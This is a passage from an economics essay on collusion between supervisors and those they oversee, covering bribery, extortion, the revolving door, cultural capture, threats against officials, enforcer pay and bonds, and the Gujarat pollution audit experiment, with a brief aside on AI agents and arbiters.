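If the principal stops paying extra for empty reports, the supervisor and the agent will forge proofs. Assuming the supervisor again gets 70 percent of the gain, the agent pays it 28 for a forged proof and keeps 72. An agent with genuine proof keeps all 100. Hard work that the supervisor sees therefore still benefits the agent under bribery, but not under extortion.

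Khalil and colleagues conclude that a principal should never allow extortion but may do best to allow some bribery. They find in their draft that, with hard evidence, the principal should deter bribery too. Extortion is less of a concern if the agent is a weak bargainer. A weak agent pays larger bribes, which punish it more, so the principal can offer the supervisor a smaller reward for refusing them. Good job prospects elsewhere also protect the agent, because the principal must then pay it a wage that depends less on the report.

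*Honest Agents in a Corrupt Equilibrium* (Henke, 2015) reaches the same conclusion about tolerating bribery in a model of taxation, but adds taxpayers who never bribe. These honest taxpayers cannot reduce their expected penalties through bribery as others do, and the others can pretend to be honest. A government that tolerates bribery would have to take the honest taxpayers into account.

Extortion can even save the principal money. Suppose that in Cont's model the agent would earn 100 from one report and 60 from an empty one. A supervisor that can threaten to send the empty report can take the difference of 40 from the agent. If 40 percent of any favour is lost on the way, the supervisor receives only 24. The principal can instead pay the agent 60 and give the supervisor the 24 directly, which saves 16. This works because the report is about the agent's productivity, which the agent cannot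 change. In Khalil and colleagues' model the report is about effort, and an agent that expects to lose its reward has less reason to work.

### Who sides with whom

Tirole argued that coalitions form among the parties who have information, and that these parties need not be at the bottom of the hierarchy. For example, a judge and the police can collude against the accused.

Part of the judge's job is to check the police's evidence, so in this example the police are the agent and the accused is among those who depend on the judge's supervision. An officer who often appears before the same judge can return the judge's favours and notice when the judge returns theirs. The accused may be in court only once and may never learn what evidence is missing.

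The parties to an agreement can be in similarly unequal positions. Each is a principal, because it relies on the arbiter to watch the other, and also an agent, because the arbiter watches it too. Suppose a company brings 200 disputes a year to the same arbiter, each with a different customer. The company can see whether the arbiter tends to favour it and can take its business elsewhere, while each customer sees only one verdict. If the parties are two AI agents, the one that better understands how the arbiter reaches its verdicts might have a similar advantage.

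Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that the division of bargaining power between supervisor and agent does not matter as long as the supervisor has some. It does matter in *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2023), whose model also allows extortion. The paper finds that a principal gains nothing from hiring a supervisor with less bargaining power than the agent. But a supervisor strong enough to be useful to the principal may also be strong enough to extort money from the agent.

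An arbiter must be able to impose penalties large enough to make breaking an agreement unprofitable. If a party could gain 5 million dollars by breaking it and the arbiter detects half of all breaches, the penalty has to be at least 10 million. The arbiter can then threaten a party that kept the agreement with the same penalty and demand almost 10 million for a fair verdict. If the penalty goes to the other party, that party would pay the arbiter nearly as much for a false verdict.

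Suppose a party that keeps the agreement has a 10 percent chance of a false verdict against it. It can expect to lose 1 million by keeping the agreement and 5 million by breaking it, a difference of 4 million. To restore the difference to 5 million, the penalty has to rise from 10 million to 12.5 million. A party that keeps the agreement can then expect to lose 1.25 million to false verdicts, and if it values the agreement at less than that, it would do better not to sign. If the arbiter caught every breach and could not invent any, a penalty of about 5 million would be enough. Evidence that is hard to hide or forge, such as tamper-evident records of what AI agents did, would therefore let the parties give their arbiter less power over them.

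## How favours are paid and side deals enforced

In the models so far, bribes are always paid as promised. Tirole assumed this, as did most economists who followed him. But once the board has received a clean report, the mill has no reason to pay the auditor for it, and the auditor can hardly sue. If the mill pays first, the auditor can keep the money and tell the truth anyway. A side deal therefore needs a means of payment and a reason for both parties to keep their word. The two are connected, because some favours are much easier to promise credibly than others.

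### Cash, gifts and fees

A cash payment reaches the supervisor at full value, but it is illegal and can leave traces. Leppamaki (1997), in *An Economic Theory of Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing in Organisations*, argues that people inside organisations more often collude by exchanging favours, which they can do only if each has something the other wants. In his model, if the principal uses only the supervisor's report on the agent, the agent has no favour to return and collusion does not arise. If the principal also asks the agent about the supervisor, it learns more, but the two can now trade good reports. The principal is therefore sometimes better off ignoring some of the information it could have. For instance, if Gujarat's board asked mills to rate their auditors, the mills would have a new way to reward them.

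Companies can also give regulators gifts. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, describes the Minerals Management Service, an American agency that collected royalties from companies extracting oil and gas on public land and offshore. Staff in one of its programmes accepted meals, drinks and lodging from the industry, against federal ethics rules. These gifts were worth very little next to an oil royalty, so they probably mattered more for the friendships they built than as payment.

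Money can also reach a supervisor legally. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, depended on fees from the banks it supervised. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) says the agency seemed to court these "customers" by promising lax regulation. The agency let one of them, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was. As in the Gujarat scheme, nobody has to hide the payment, and a dissatisfied bank can enforce the understanding by leaving.

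### Why the two keep their word

Two parties who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep their promises. The low-cost mill gains 2 million rupees a year when the auditor hides its costs. Suppose again that 40 percent of any favour is lost before it reaches the auditor. The mill delivers the favour after the auditor submits the report. If it fails to deliver, the auditor reports honestly from then on. The mill therefore weighs the favour it owes now against the gains it would lose later.

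If the mill expects one more year with this auditor, it will keep its promise of a favour costing up to 1 million. Breaking the promise would forfeit next year's deal, which is worth 1 million to the mill after paying for that year's favour. If the mill expects more years, it can credibly promise a larger favour.

| Further years the mill expects | Costliest favour it will honour (rupees) | Value of that favour to the auditor (rupees) |
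|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 million | 600,000 |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 900,000 |
| 9 | 1.8 million | 1.08 million |

The last column also shows the bonus the board would need to pay to keep the auditor honest. This bonus approaches 1.2 million, the figure for a deal that a court would enforce, only when the relationship is very long.

The example assumes that nobody knows which year will be the last. If they did, the mill would not pay in that year, so the auditor would report honestly. The mill would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the year before, and so on back to the first year. Real people are rarely that consistent, but a fixed end date should still make promises less reliable. Tirole saw this as a reason for a principal to keep relationships between supervisors and agents short, even though supervisors who move on take useful experience with them. Rotating auditors is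 one way to keep these relationships short.

Martimort's *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999) bases a theory of capture on repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. Martimort derives the transfer cost, which Laffont and Tirole had taken as given, from the institutions within which the agency and the group meet. In his model, how regulation develops depends on how patient the legislature, the regulator and the firm are, and on what each knows.

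The "life cycle" in the title echoes the political scientist Marver Bernstein's 1955 argument that agencies start out vigorous and end up as partners of the industry they regulate. Repeated dealings can produce this pattern. A mill cannot tell whether a new auditor will stay or keep quiet, so it starts with small favours. After ten years of kept promises, both sides can risk larger favours. An agency's age alone does not determine whether it is captured, though. The Civil Aeronautics Board was about 40 years old when reformers took it over and helped to dismantle airline regulation.

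A mill and an auditor that will never do business again can still hold each other to a deal by blackmail. After one false report, the mill can prove that the auditor lied, and the auditor can prove that the mill paid for it. Neither gains by talking as long as exposure would hurt both.

The arrangement is less stable if only one party has something to fear. Leppamaki points out that a blackmailer who has been paid still has the information and cannot commit to not asking for more. In his model, the victim may still pay, and the price includes a premium that makes staying silent more worthwhile for the blackmailer than taking the money and talking. An auditor who accepts one bribe may therefore find it hard to refuse the next, even at a lower price.

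### A job in the industry

De Chiara and Schwarz explain why promising an official a job after leaving office can work better than a hidden payment. The promise looks especially weak, because the official has no more favours to give by the time the firm has to deliver. But when a firm hires a lenient regulator, the regulators still in office can see it, so the firm gains a public reputation for rewarding leniency, which a secret bribe can't give it. They also find that banning all such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that allows them or not depending on what the official reported.

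Officials often move from an agency to the industry it oversees, a pattern known as the revolving door. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop Revolving Door* cites a count of 789 notices over five years in which former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, disclosed that they would represent companies before the agency. Some had left only days earlier. The count does not show whether any of them had been lenient towards a future employer. An official who wants a job in industry might be lenient to get one, but might also be tough to show skill. The prospect of a job may also have no effect on how officials act, and firms may just hire a certain kind of official.

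In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a 2018 working paper revised in 2024, Tabakovic and Wollmann studied American patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves protection and how broad that protection should be. Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door*, a law firm's account of the study, puts the sample at over 10,000 examiners and over 1 million applications. About 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms that file applications for inventors, and they had been more likely to grant patents than colleagues who stayed.

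Selection alone could explain that difference, since easygoing examiners may prefer private practice. But the examiners who left also granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate in their appendix that examiners eliminated 1.42 fewer claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent covers) for those firms, although some estimates there are sensitive to extreme values.

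Even this could be innocent, because a firm may hire an examiner it got on with, and the examiner may have had no job in mind at the time. Two further results make that explanation less likely. An earlier draft, *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (2017), found that examiners were also lenient towards firms they might plausibly have joined, which it inferred from the firms' locations. The leniency was also weaker during recessions, when firms were hiring fewer examiners. Friendship with local lawyers could explain the first result, but it should not weaken in a recession.

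The patents were also broader, and later patents cited them less, so the favoured firms were probably not just sending in better applications. This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job makes examiners lenient, but it does not show that they had an agreement with the firms. An examiner may be generous to law firms in a city they hope to move to without ever having discussed a job with any of them.

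The evidence on SEC lawyers points the other way. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) examined whether the agency's trial lawyers who want private jobs enforce the law more aggressively, to develop and display expertise, or hold back to please prospective employers. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012) reports the results of an early draft, which covered 336 lawyers and civil suits from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had tended to be tougher. They were more likely to refer a case to the Justice Department or to name a chief executive as a defendant.

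This counts against the idea that lawyers generally get their next job by being lenient. It is weaker evidence that the prospect of a job makes them tougher, because defence firms may hire the best litigators, who would have been tough anyway. Hayes (2015), in a published discussion of the paper, addresses how the researchers measured revolving-door incentives, which nobody can observe directly.

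The study also examined only cases that had reached litigation. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, an investigator at a watchdog group said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before that stage. A lawyer who dropped a case as a favour to a future employer would not appear lenient in the data, because there would be no suit to examine.

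The two results may both be right, because the future employers want different things. A patent law firm gains directly when an examiner grants its application. A defence firm sells protection against the SEC, so it gets less business if the SEC is timid. It may also value a lawyer who knows how to win SEC cases more than one who has let a client off.

Bank regulators seem closer to the SEC lawyers. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American federal and state regulators from publicly available CVs. More regulators left for the private sector during booms and during periods of intense enforcement. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, we would expect fewer to leave when enforcement was strict. The researchers preferred a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which strict and complicated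 regulation makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks. But they compared worker flows with the overall amount of enforcement, which cannot show whether a particular examiner spared a particular bank. Banks may also hire more regulators when enforcement is strict because they need the help.

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. A more recent survey, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), finds that the verdict on the revolving door varies by agency. It cites the patent study as consistent with capture, and Cox and Thomas for the concern that the SEC's division heads may absorb cultural biases. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. A principal who wants to know whether the prospect of a later job will corrupt a supervisor should first ask what the future employer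 gains from a lenient report, and whether that employer could recognise one.

### Information and a quiet life

A regulated firm can also make its supervisor's job easier by answering questions promptly, not complaining to the supervisor's superiors and staying out of court. The firm gives up almost nothing by doing this favour. The favour also needs no separate enforcement, because the firm can stop cooperating as soon as the supervisor becomes difficult.

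Public criticism works in a similar way. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) quotes Adam Smith's 1776 observation that a member of parliament who supported the manufacturers' monopolies gained a reputation for understanding trade, while one who opposed them faced abuse and insults. A regulator has a similar incentive to favour the firm, because the firm notices every unjustified penalty and can complain about it, but the public seldom notices an unjustified pardon until something goes wrong.

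Information is more valuable to the supervisor and harder to condemn as a favour. Regulators need information that firms hold, and Reiss argues that firms share it more readily with a friendly regulator. Her main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which in 1975 began waiving penalties for airlines and their staff if they reported their own safety problems. It made such agreements with 73 carriers between 1990 and 2009, and the programmes generated about 900,000 reports. Much of that information would not have been available otherwise.

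The same agency also provides one of her examples of a regulator getting too close to a firm. In 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes turned out to be flying in breach of a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently warned of the cracks as early as 2003, but a more senior inspector was close to Southwest's management and no action followed. FAA staff had also told the airline about inspections in advance.

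Reiss concludes that capture and useful collaboration differ only in degree, or that people tell them apart only by their results. She acknowledges that she cannot attribute the long fall in fatal accidents to the reporting programmes, because many other things also changed. But one difference is visible before the results are in. The waiver was a published rule, open to many airlines, and the FAA's leadership knew what it was giving up in exchange for the reports. In Southwest's case, a few officials privately excused the airline from enforcement, and the agency got nothing in return.

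Relying on a firm's information can distort a regulator's judgment even if all of it is true. A firm that pays for research saves the regulator the expense, but it also decides what to study and what to publish. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's idea of "information capture", in which interest groups bury an agency in complex material, exploiting its duty to consider every submission. Groups with fewer experts then find it harder to take part.

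### Shared outlook and status

No payment is necessary if the supervisor already sees things as the agent does. Kwak calls this *cultural capture*, in which the supervisor favours the industry because the two share mostly unspoken assumptions about the world. He says regulators are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they consider part of their own group, people they look up to, or people they know socially.

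He relies largely on experiments for the first two. People sorted into arbitrary groups trust members of their own group more and reward them more generously. In one experiment, participants offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, though the labels were close to random. These effects are well documented in laboratories, but the stakes there are small and nobody has to justify a decision to superiors, so it is harder to say how strong the effects are in a regulatory agency.

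Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial agencies registered as lobbyists, so lobbyists and regulators were often the same sort of people at different points in their careers. Kwak also notes that until 2010 no federal agency had consumer protection as its main purpose, and people who wanted to protect consumers rarely became bank regulators. When staff from the new consumer agency visited a large financial institution, a bank examiner from another agency said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the examiner for one of the visitors.

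Regulators can also have more contact with one side than the other. According to ProMarket, SEC lawyers work constantly with defence lawyers, who tend to be hostile to private securities suits, but hardly ever meet the lawyers who bring those suits.

Kwak concedes that it is usually impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a case. In one of his examples, a customer sued Citibank over late fees that were illegal in California. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest, which meant that only South Dakota law applied. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The regulator may have adopted the industry's view, but one can also argue that sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper.

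Internal records are sometimes more revealing. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) discusses emails from the SEC's investigation of Goldman Sachs over Abacus, a mortgage investment. One lawyer wanted to pursue senior executives and warned colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people they were investigating. The head of the team wrote of defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing." Kwak takes this as sympathy with a whole class of defendants. He also says he cannot judge whether the SEC would have won the broader case, and the prospect of losing would have been a sufficient reason not to bring it.

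The remedies in Tirole's model work less well against cultural capture. A bonus for disclosing evidence works on a supervisor who knows that the agent has done wrong and is tempted to hide it. It does much less if the supervisor sees nothing wrong in the same evidence. Cultural capture also involves no side contract, so the principal has none to disrupt by making promises harder to keep.

### Threats

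An agent can also threaten to punish a supervisor who refuses to cooperate. "Plata o Plomo?", by Dal Bó and colleagues, is named after the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials between silver (a bribe) and lead (a bullet). The paper applies the same reasoning to threats of lawsuits and smear campaigns.

In their model, an official who does a corrupt favour bears a personal cost of *c*, which can include a bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. The interest group offers a bribe of *b* and threatens a punishment of *p* if the official refuses. The official gives in if

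*b* + *p* ≥ *c*.

A threat can therefore replace part of the bribe, and the group has to carry it out only against officials who refuse. Some will always refuse, because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them.

Suppose *c* is 100,000 dollars and one official in five always refuses. Delivering a bribe or a punishment worth 100,000 costs the group 100,000, and this cost rises with the square of the size, so delivering one worth 20,000 costs only 4,000. With bribes alone, the group must pay 100,000, so it will try only for favours worth at least that much. If it can also make threats, its cheapest approach is to offer 20,000 and threaten a punishment of 80,000. This costs an average of 16,000 per official approached. Since four officials in five give in, the group gains on average from seeking any favour worth more than 20,000.

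The bribe is now a fifth of its earlier size, but corruption is profitable in many more cases. Small bribes are therefore poor evidence that a group has little influence. The official is 80,000 worse off whether he gives in or refuses, so capable people with good alternatives stay away from the job. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the official believes the threat. That assumption is safe for a group with a reputation for violence but not for an ordinary company.

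In 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. Interest groups can also threaten officials with lawsuits. During Argentina's financial crisis in the same year, the new president of the central bank asked for legal immunity because banks could easily sue their regulators, which made it hard to recruit good directors. He resigned when Congress refused. Immunity also protects corrupt officials, so Dal Bó and colleagues expect it to reduce corruption only where the courts are weak and interest groups can misuse them.

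Threats complicate paying a supervisor to be honest. If a corrupt official who gets caught loses the job, higher pay raises *c*. In the example, if *c* doubles to 200,000, a group will seek a favour only if it is worth at least 80,000, so fewer groups will try. But those that do will threaten a punishment of 160,000, twice as much as before. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found both effects among politicians in places with criminal organisations. Better-paid politicians were significantly more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, and they were also more exposed to criminal violence. Higher pay worked mainly by changing how politicians behaved in office, and less by attracting better candidates.

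## Paying the supervisor to stay honest

Higher pay made politicians in places with criminal organisations more honest, mostly because they had more to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, used this idea to work out how much an inspector or police officer must stand to lose for a bribe not to be worth taking. They proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and making those who take bribes forfeit the extra pay.

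### The sum at risk

Suppose a mill offers an auditor 50,000 rupees to hide a breach, and the board has a 10 percent chance of finding out. An auditor that cares only about averages will refuse if

*p* · *L* ≥ *b*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* what the auditor loses if the board finds out and *b* the bribe. Here *L* has to be at least 500,000, or 450,000 if the board also confiscates the bribe.

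That loss could be future pay. An auditor who earns 50,000 a year more than in any other job, and expects ten more years of it, has 500,000 at risk, leaving interest aside. With two years to go, the same auditor has only 100,000 at risk and would take the bribe. The extra pay therefore deters bribery better as a pension of 500,000 that a corrupt auditor forfeits, because the whole sum is then at risk in every year of the career.

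A job with such a pension would attract far more applicants than the board needs, so the board can recover the money by charging each new auditor an entrance fee of 500,000. The fee and the pension together amount to a bond, which the auditor deposits, collects interest on while in office and gets back on leaving with a clean record. Keeping the auditor honest then costs the board only the price of the checks, and an honest auditor loses nothing. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a bond would spare Congress the cost of the agency's bonus, if the agency could afford to post the bond.

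The amount each auditor must stand to lose also depends on how many auditors each checker covers. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes a model in which the wage needed to keep employees working rises in proportion to the number each supervisor watches. The sum needed to deter bribes rises in the same way. If a board official covers ten auditors and can recheck one, each auditor needs 500,000 at risk. If the official covers twenty, the chance of detection falls to 5 percent and the sum doubles to 1 million.

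Checks cost money and threats cost little. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* recounts Becker's 1968 point that the cheapest deterrent combines a minute chance of detection with an enormous penalty. For the auditor, that might mean rechecking one report in 10,000 and fining anyone who lied 500 million rupees. But people can't pay more than they have, so Polinsky and Shavell cap the fine on a corrupt enforcer at the enforcer's wealth. They suggest raising wages to give the enforcer more to lose, though the state then has to fund those wages through taxes, which have their own costs.

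### Letting enforcers keep the fine

Becker and Stigler also proposed letting private firms enforce the law for profit. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes the scheme, in which firms would investigate and prosecute violations, including crimes. A firm would keep the whole fine if it won its case and pay the defendant's legal costs if it lost. It would have little reason to take a bribe, because no offender would pay more than the fine to escape it. The supervisor who buys the whole enterprise in Tirole's model resists bribes for the same reason.

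England relied on something similar for centuries. The authorities paid bounties for convictions, the Crown split fines with the enforcer, and there were no public prosecutors. England gradually abandoned this system during the nineteenth century. Landes and Posner suspected that leaving so much enforcement to the state had sound economic reasons behind it.

Their main objection is that private firms would enforce the law too much. If an offence does $1,000 of harm, a government could catch every offender and fine each of them $1,000, or catch one in ten and fine them $10,000. Offenders expect to lose $1,000 either way, but the second approach takes far less policing. A private firm would earn $10,000 from each conviction, so it would try to catch more than one in ten.

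Suppose a conviction costs 2,000 dollars when enforcers catch 10 percent of offenders, and the cost rises in proportion to the share caught. New firms will enter the business until a conviction costs the 10,000 dollars it brings in, which happens when enforcers catch 50 percent of offenders. Offenders then expect to lose 5,000 dollars for doing 1,000 dollars of harm. The firms spend 5,000 dollars per offence, while the government would have spent 200 dollars by catching 10 percent.

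A lower fine only partly solves this. With a fine of about 4,470 dollars, private firms would catch about 22 percent of offenders, and the expected loss would return to 1,000 dollars. But competition leaves the firms no profit, so they spend everything they collect. The same deterrence therefore costs 1,000 dollars per offence, five times as much as under the government.

The government could instead keep the fine at 10,000 and tax away 8,000 of it. Firms would then earn 2,000 per conviction and catch one offender in ten, as intended. But an offender could now offer a firm 5,000 to drop the case, and both would gain. A reward large enough to make firms refuse such bribes would also make them search too much.

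This result depends on competition, because each firm ignores its own small effect on the number of offenders. A monopoly enforcer may search too little. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* builds on Polinsky's 1980 argument that such an enforcer holds back because strong deterrence reduces its revenue. An auditor whose only income was fines from a single district would earn nothing if every mill complied. Enforcers on commission may also neglect work that earns them no credit. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a police officer who won't help a colleague's investigation if the colleague would collect the reward. Rewarding enforcers for proving violations also gives them a reason to invent violations.

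### When a small reform backfires

*Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) models a pollution inspector who may take a bribe from a factory. According to *VI. Incentive Payments for Civil Servants* (2013), an online summary of the model, the regulator sets the inspector's commission on the fines the factory pays, as well as penalties on the inspector for taking a bribe and on the factory for giving one. The factory chooses how much to pollute while the inspector chooses how hard to look. If the inspector finds pollution, the two bargain over a bribe.

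Suppose the factory owes a fine of 100,000 rupees. If the inspector and the factory make a deal, each expects to lose 20,000 in penalties, allowing for the chance that the regulator never finds out. They split the gain from the deal equally.

| Inspector's commission | Least the inspector will accept | Most the factory will pay | Bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 30,000 | 80,000 | 55,000 |
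| 30 percent | 50,000 | 80,000 | 65,000 |
| 50 percent | 70,000 | 80,000 | 75,000 |
| 60 percent | 80,000 | 80,000 | none |

Raising the commission only makes the bribe larger until the commission reaches 60 percent, because the inspector wants compensation for the reward he gives up. A regulator that tested an increase from 10 to 30 percent and measured bribes would conclude that the reform had failed. At 60 percent, there is nothing left to gain from a deal, so the inspector reports the pollution.

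A heavier penalty on the inspector also raises the bribe. If his expected penalty rises from 20,000 to 40,000 while the commission stays at 10 percent, the bribe rises from 55,000 to 65,000, just as it does when the commission rises to 30 percent. But the two reforms affect pollution in opposite ways. To see why, suppose the inspector starts with an even chance of finding the pollution, and that this chance is proportional to what he gains by finding it.

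| | Inspector's net gain from finding pollution | Chance of finding it | Factory's expected cost of polluting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 35,000 | 50 percent | 37,500 |
| Higher commission | 45,000 | 64 percent | about 54,600 |
| Higher penalty on the inspector | 25,000 | 36 percent | about 30,400 |

With the higher commission, the inspector looks harder and the factory has more reason to stay clean. With the higher penalty, the factory pays more if it is caught, but the inspector looks less often, so polluting costs the factory less on average. In the model, an inspector also has less reason to look if the factory pollutes less, which the figures leave out. Mookherjee and Png find that a higher commission still reduces pollution on balance, while a higher penalty for corruption may increase it.

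The regulator can shrink the bribe by moving the penalty from the inspector to the factory. If the factory expects to lose 40,000 and the inspector nothing, the bribe falls from 55,000 to 35,000. Legal systems, however, usually punish the person who takes the bribe more severely than the person who pays it. In this example, the smaller bribe doesn't change anyone's behaviour, because the inspector still gains 35,000 and the factory still loses 75,000, including its penalty.

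Bribes give inspectors a reason to look for pollution, but an official reward can give them the same reason. Mookherjee and Png call bribery an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and conclude that society should wipe out corruption. In the example, the regulator could replace the bribe by cutting the fine to 75,000 and paying the inspector 35,000 for reporting the pollution. The polluter and the inspector would then be exactly as well off as before the reform, and the penalties would be just large enough to rule out a deal between them.

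### When some bribery is worth tolerating

Ending bribery with an official reward can still do more harm than good, partly because of false accusations. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, an inspector stops taking bribes when the reward for reporting a violation, plus both sides' expected fines for bribery, at least equals the fine for the violation. If the state in the example with the 10,000-dollar fine also detects one bribe in ten and fines each side 10,000 dollars for it, the expected bribery fines total 2,000 dollars and the reward would have to be at least 8,000 dollars.

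A reward that high would let inspectors profit from accusing innocent people. The best policy in the example is to pay inspectors only 638 dollars, the most the state can offer without making false accusations profitable, and to let offenders bribe their way out for 7,546 dollars. An offender then expects to lose 935 dollars. When the state does nothing about corruption, breaking the law adds 539 dollars to a person's expected loss. If inspectors bargain less well and have fewer chances to frame people, the best reward is 9,600 dollars. Offenders then stop paying bribes, but innocent people pay inspectors 9,386 dollars each to avoid a false charge.

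Kofman and Lawarree's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) gives another reason to tolerate some bribery. The bonus also goes to auditors who would have refused bribes without it. Suppose 100 auditors each find a mill that owes a fine of 100,000 rupees. A bribe loses half its value on the way to the auditor, so a bonus of 50,000 is enough to keep any auditor honest. If the board pays all 100 auditors the bonus, it spends 5 million of the 10 million in fines and keeps the other 5 million. If it pays no bonus, it collects only the fines that honest auditors report. With 80 honest auditors, it collects 8 million, so it does better without the bonus, even though the other 20 take bribes. With 30 honest auditors, it would collect only 3 million, so the bonus is worth paying.

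The board also has to consider what the mills will do, since dishonest auditors weaken deterrence. If a bribe costs a mill 70,000, a polluting mill can expect to pay 94,000 when 80 auditors are honest and 79,000 when 30 are. The loss of deterrence is modest when most auditors are honest. Henke notes that the principal also benefits in this model because the manager signs the contract without knowing which kind of auditor will come. The principal can therefore impose terms that a manager sure of meeting an honest auditor would reject.

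The calculation treats the share of honest auditors as fixed, but tolerating bribes makes the job more attractive to people who take them, and the number of honest auditors may fall from 80 to 60 after a few years of hiring. The board would also have to tell the public that it knows some of its auditors are corrupt and has decided that stopping them is too expensive. Because of these two problems, tolerating bribes would be a worse lasting policy than a one-year calculation suggests.

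### What the supervisor can lose, and who can take it

The bond of 500,000 was meant to deter a bribe of 50,000. In the earlier example, the auditor could receive up to 1.2 million rupees from the mill that hid its low costs. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the auditor would need to have 12 million at risk to deter a bribe that large. That is 500 times the 24,000 rupees that plants in Gujarat reported paying for an audit. If the board could detect half of all false reports, 2.4 million would be enough, though few individual auditors could post even that.

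*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), an earlier paper by Kofman and Lawarrée, found that heavier punishment for a manager raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A board that doubles its pollution fines may also have to double its auditors' bonds.

A large audit firm can afford a larger bond than a single auditor, but it also has more reports to sell. Suppose a firm with a bond of 500,000 audits 20 mills, each of which offers a bribe of 50,000. If it takes one, it gains 50,000 and expects to lose 50,000. If it takes all 20, it gains 1 million. The board has about an 88 percent chance of detecting at least one, so the firm expects to lose only about 440,000. To deter this, the bond would have to be about 1.14 million, or the board would have to require a separate bond for each report.

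The auditor must also be able to trust whoever holds the money. A board that keeps forfeited bonds gains 500,000 each time it declares an auditor corrupt. Suppose an honest auditor has a 5 percent chance of losing the bond this way, while one who takes a bribe has a 10 percent chance. Taking the bribe then adds only 5 percentage points to the risk, so the bond has to be 1 million to deter it, and an honest auditor loses 50,000 on average. A pension gives an employer the same motive, because it can save the money by dismissing someone shortly before retirement. Sending forfeited bonds to the public treasury would remove the board's motive, as long as the treasury doesn't return the money through the board's budget.

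The board may also fail to carry out its checks. Once the threat of a check keeps every auditor honest, checking turns up nothing, and the board can save money by quietly doing less of it. Most of the models so far assume that the principal can commit to its contract. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) dropped the assumption that it can commit to auditing, and found that an auditor who is fairly easy to corrupt can be completely useless, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud. A board in this position needs someone else to hold the bonds and order the checks. In Gujarat that could be the High Court, which imposed the audits, as long as neither the board nor the auditors can win it over.

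## Choosing, rotating and doubling supervisors

A bonus or a bond changes what an auditor can earn from a single report. But auditors in Gujarat also need work next year, and a mill that dislikes a report can hire someone else. If the mill no longer appoints or pays the auditor, it can't use future work to influence the report, and nobody has to estimate the size of a bribe first.

Duflo and colleagues tried this in a two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. They knew of no earlier reform in any market that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

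### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new scheme and left the other 240 under the old rules.

Each plant in the new scheme had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at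 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants kept dust from boiler chimneys within the limit, but the colleges found that only 41 percent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the audit readings falsely showed a plant complying.

The new scheme cut these false readings by about 80 percent but did not end them. Auditors in the scheme still reported 39 percent of dust readings just under the limit, while the back-checks found 14 percent there. Under the old rules, the figures were 73 and 19 percent. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported fewer plants as compliant when the plant had not hired them. This suggests that the improvement did not come only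 from better auditors choosing to join the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at plants in the other group. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the board punishes, which made a truthful audit a serious threat only to the worst polluters. In the board's own inspections, plants at up to one and a half times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in fewer than one in ten cases, compared with more than seven in ten for plants above ten times the limit.

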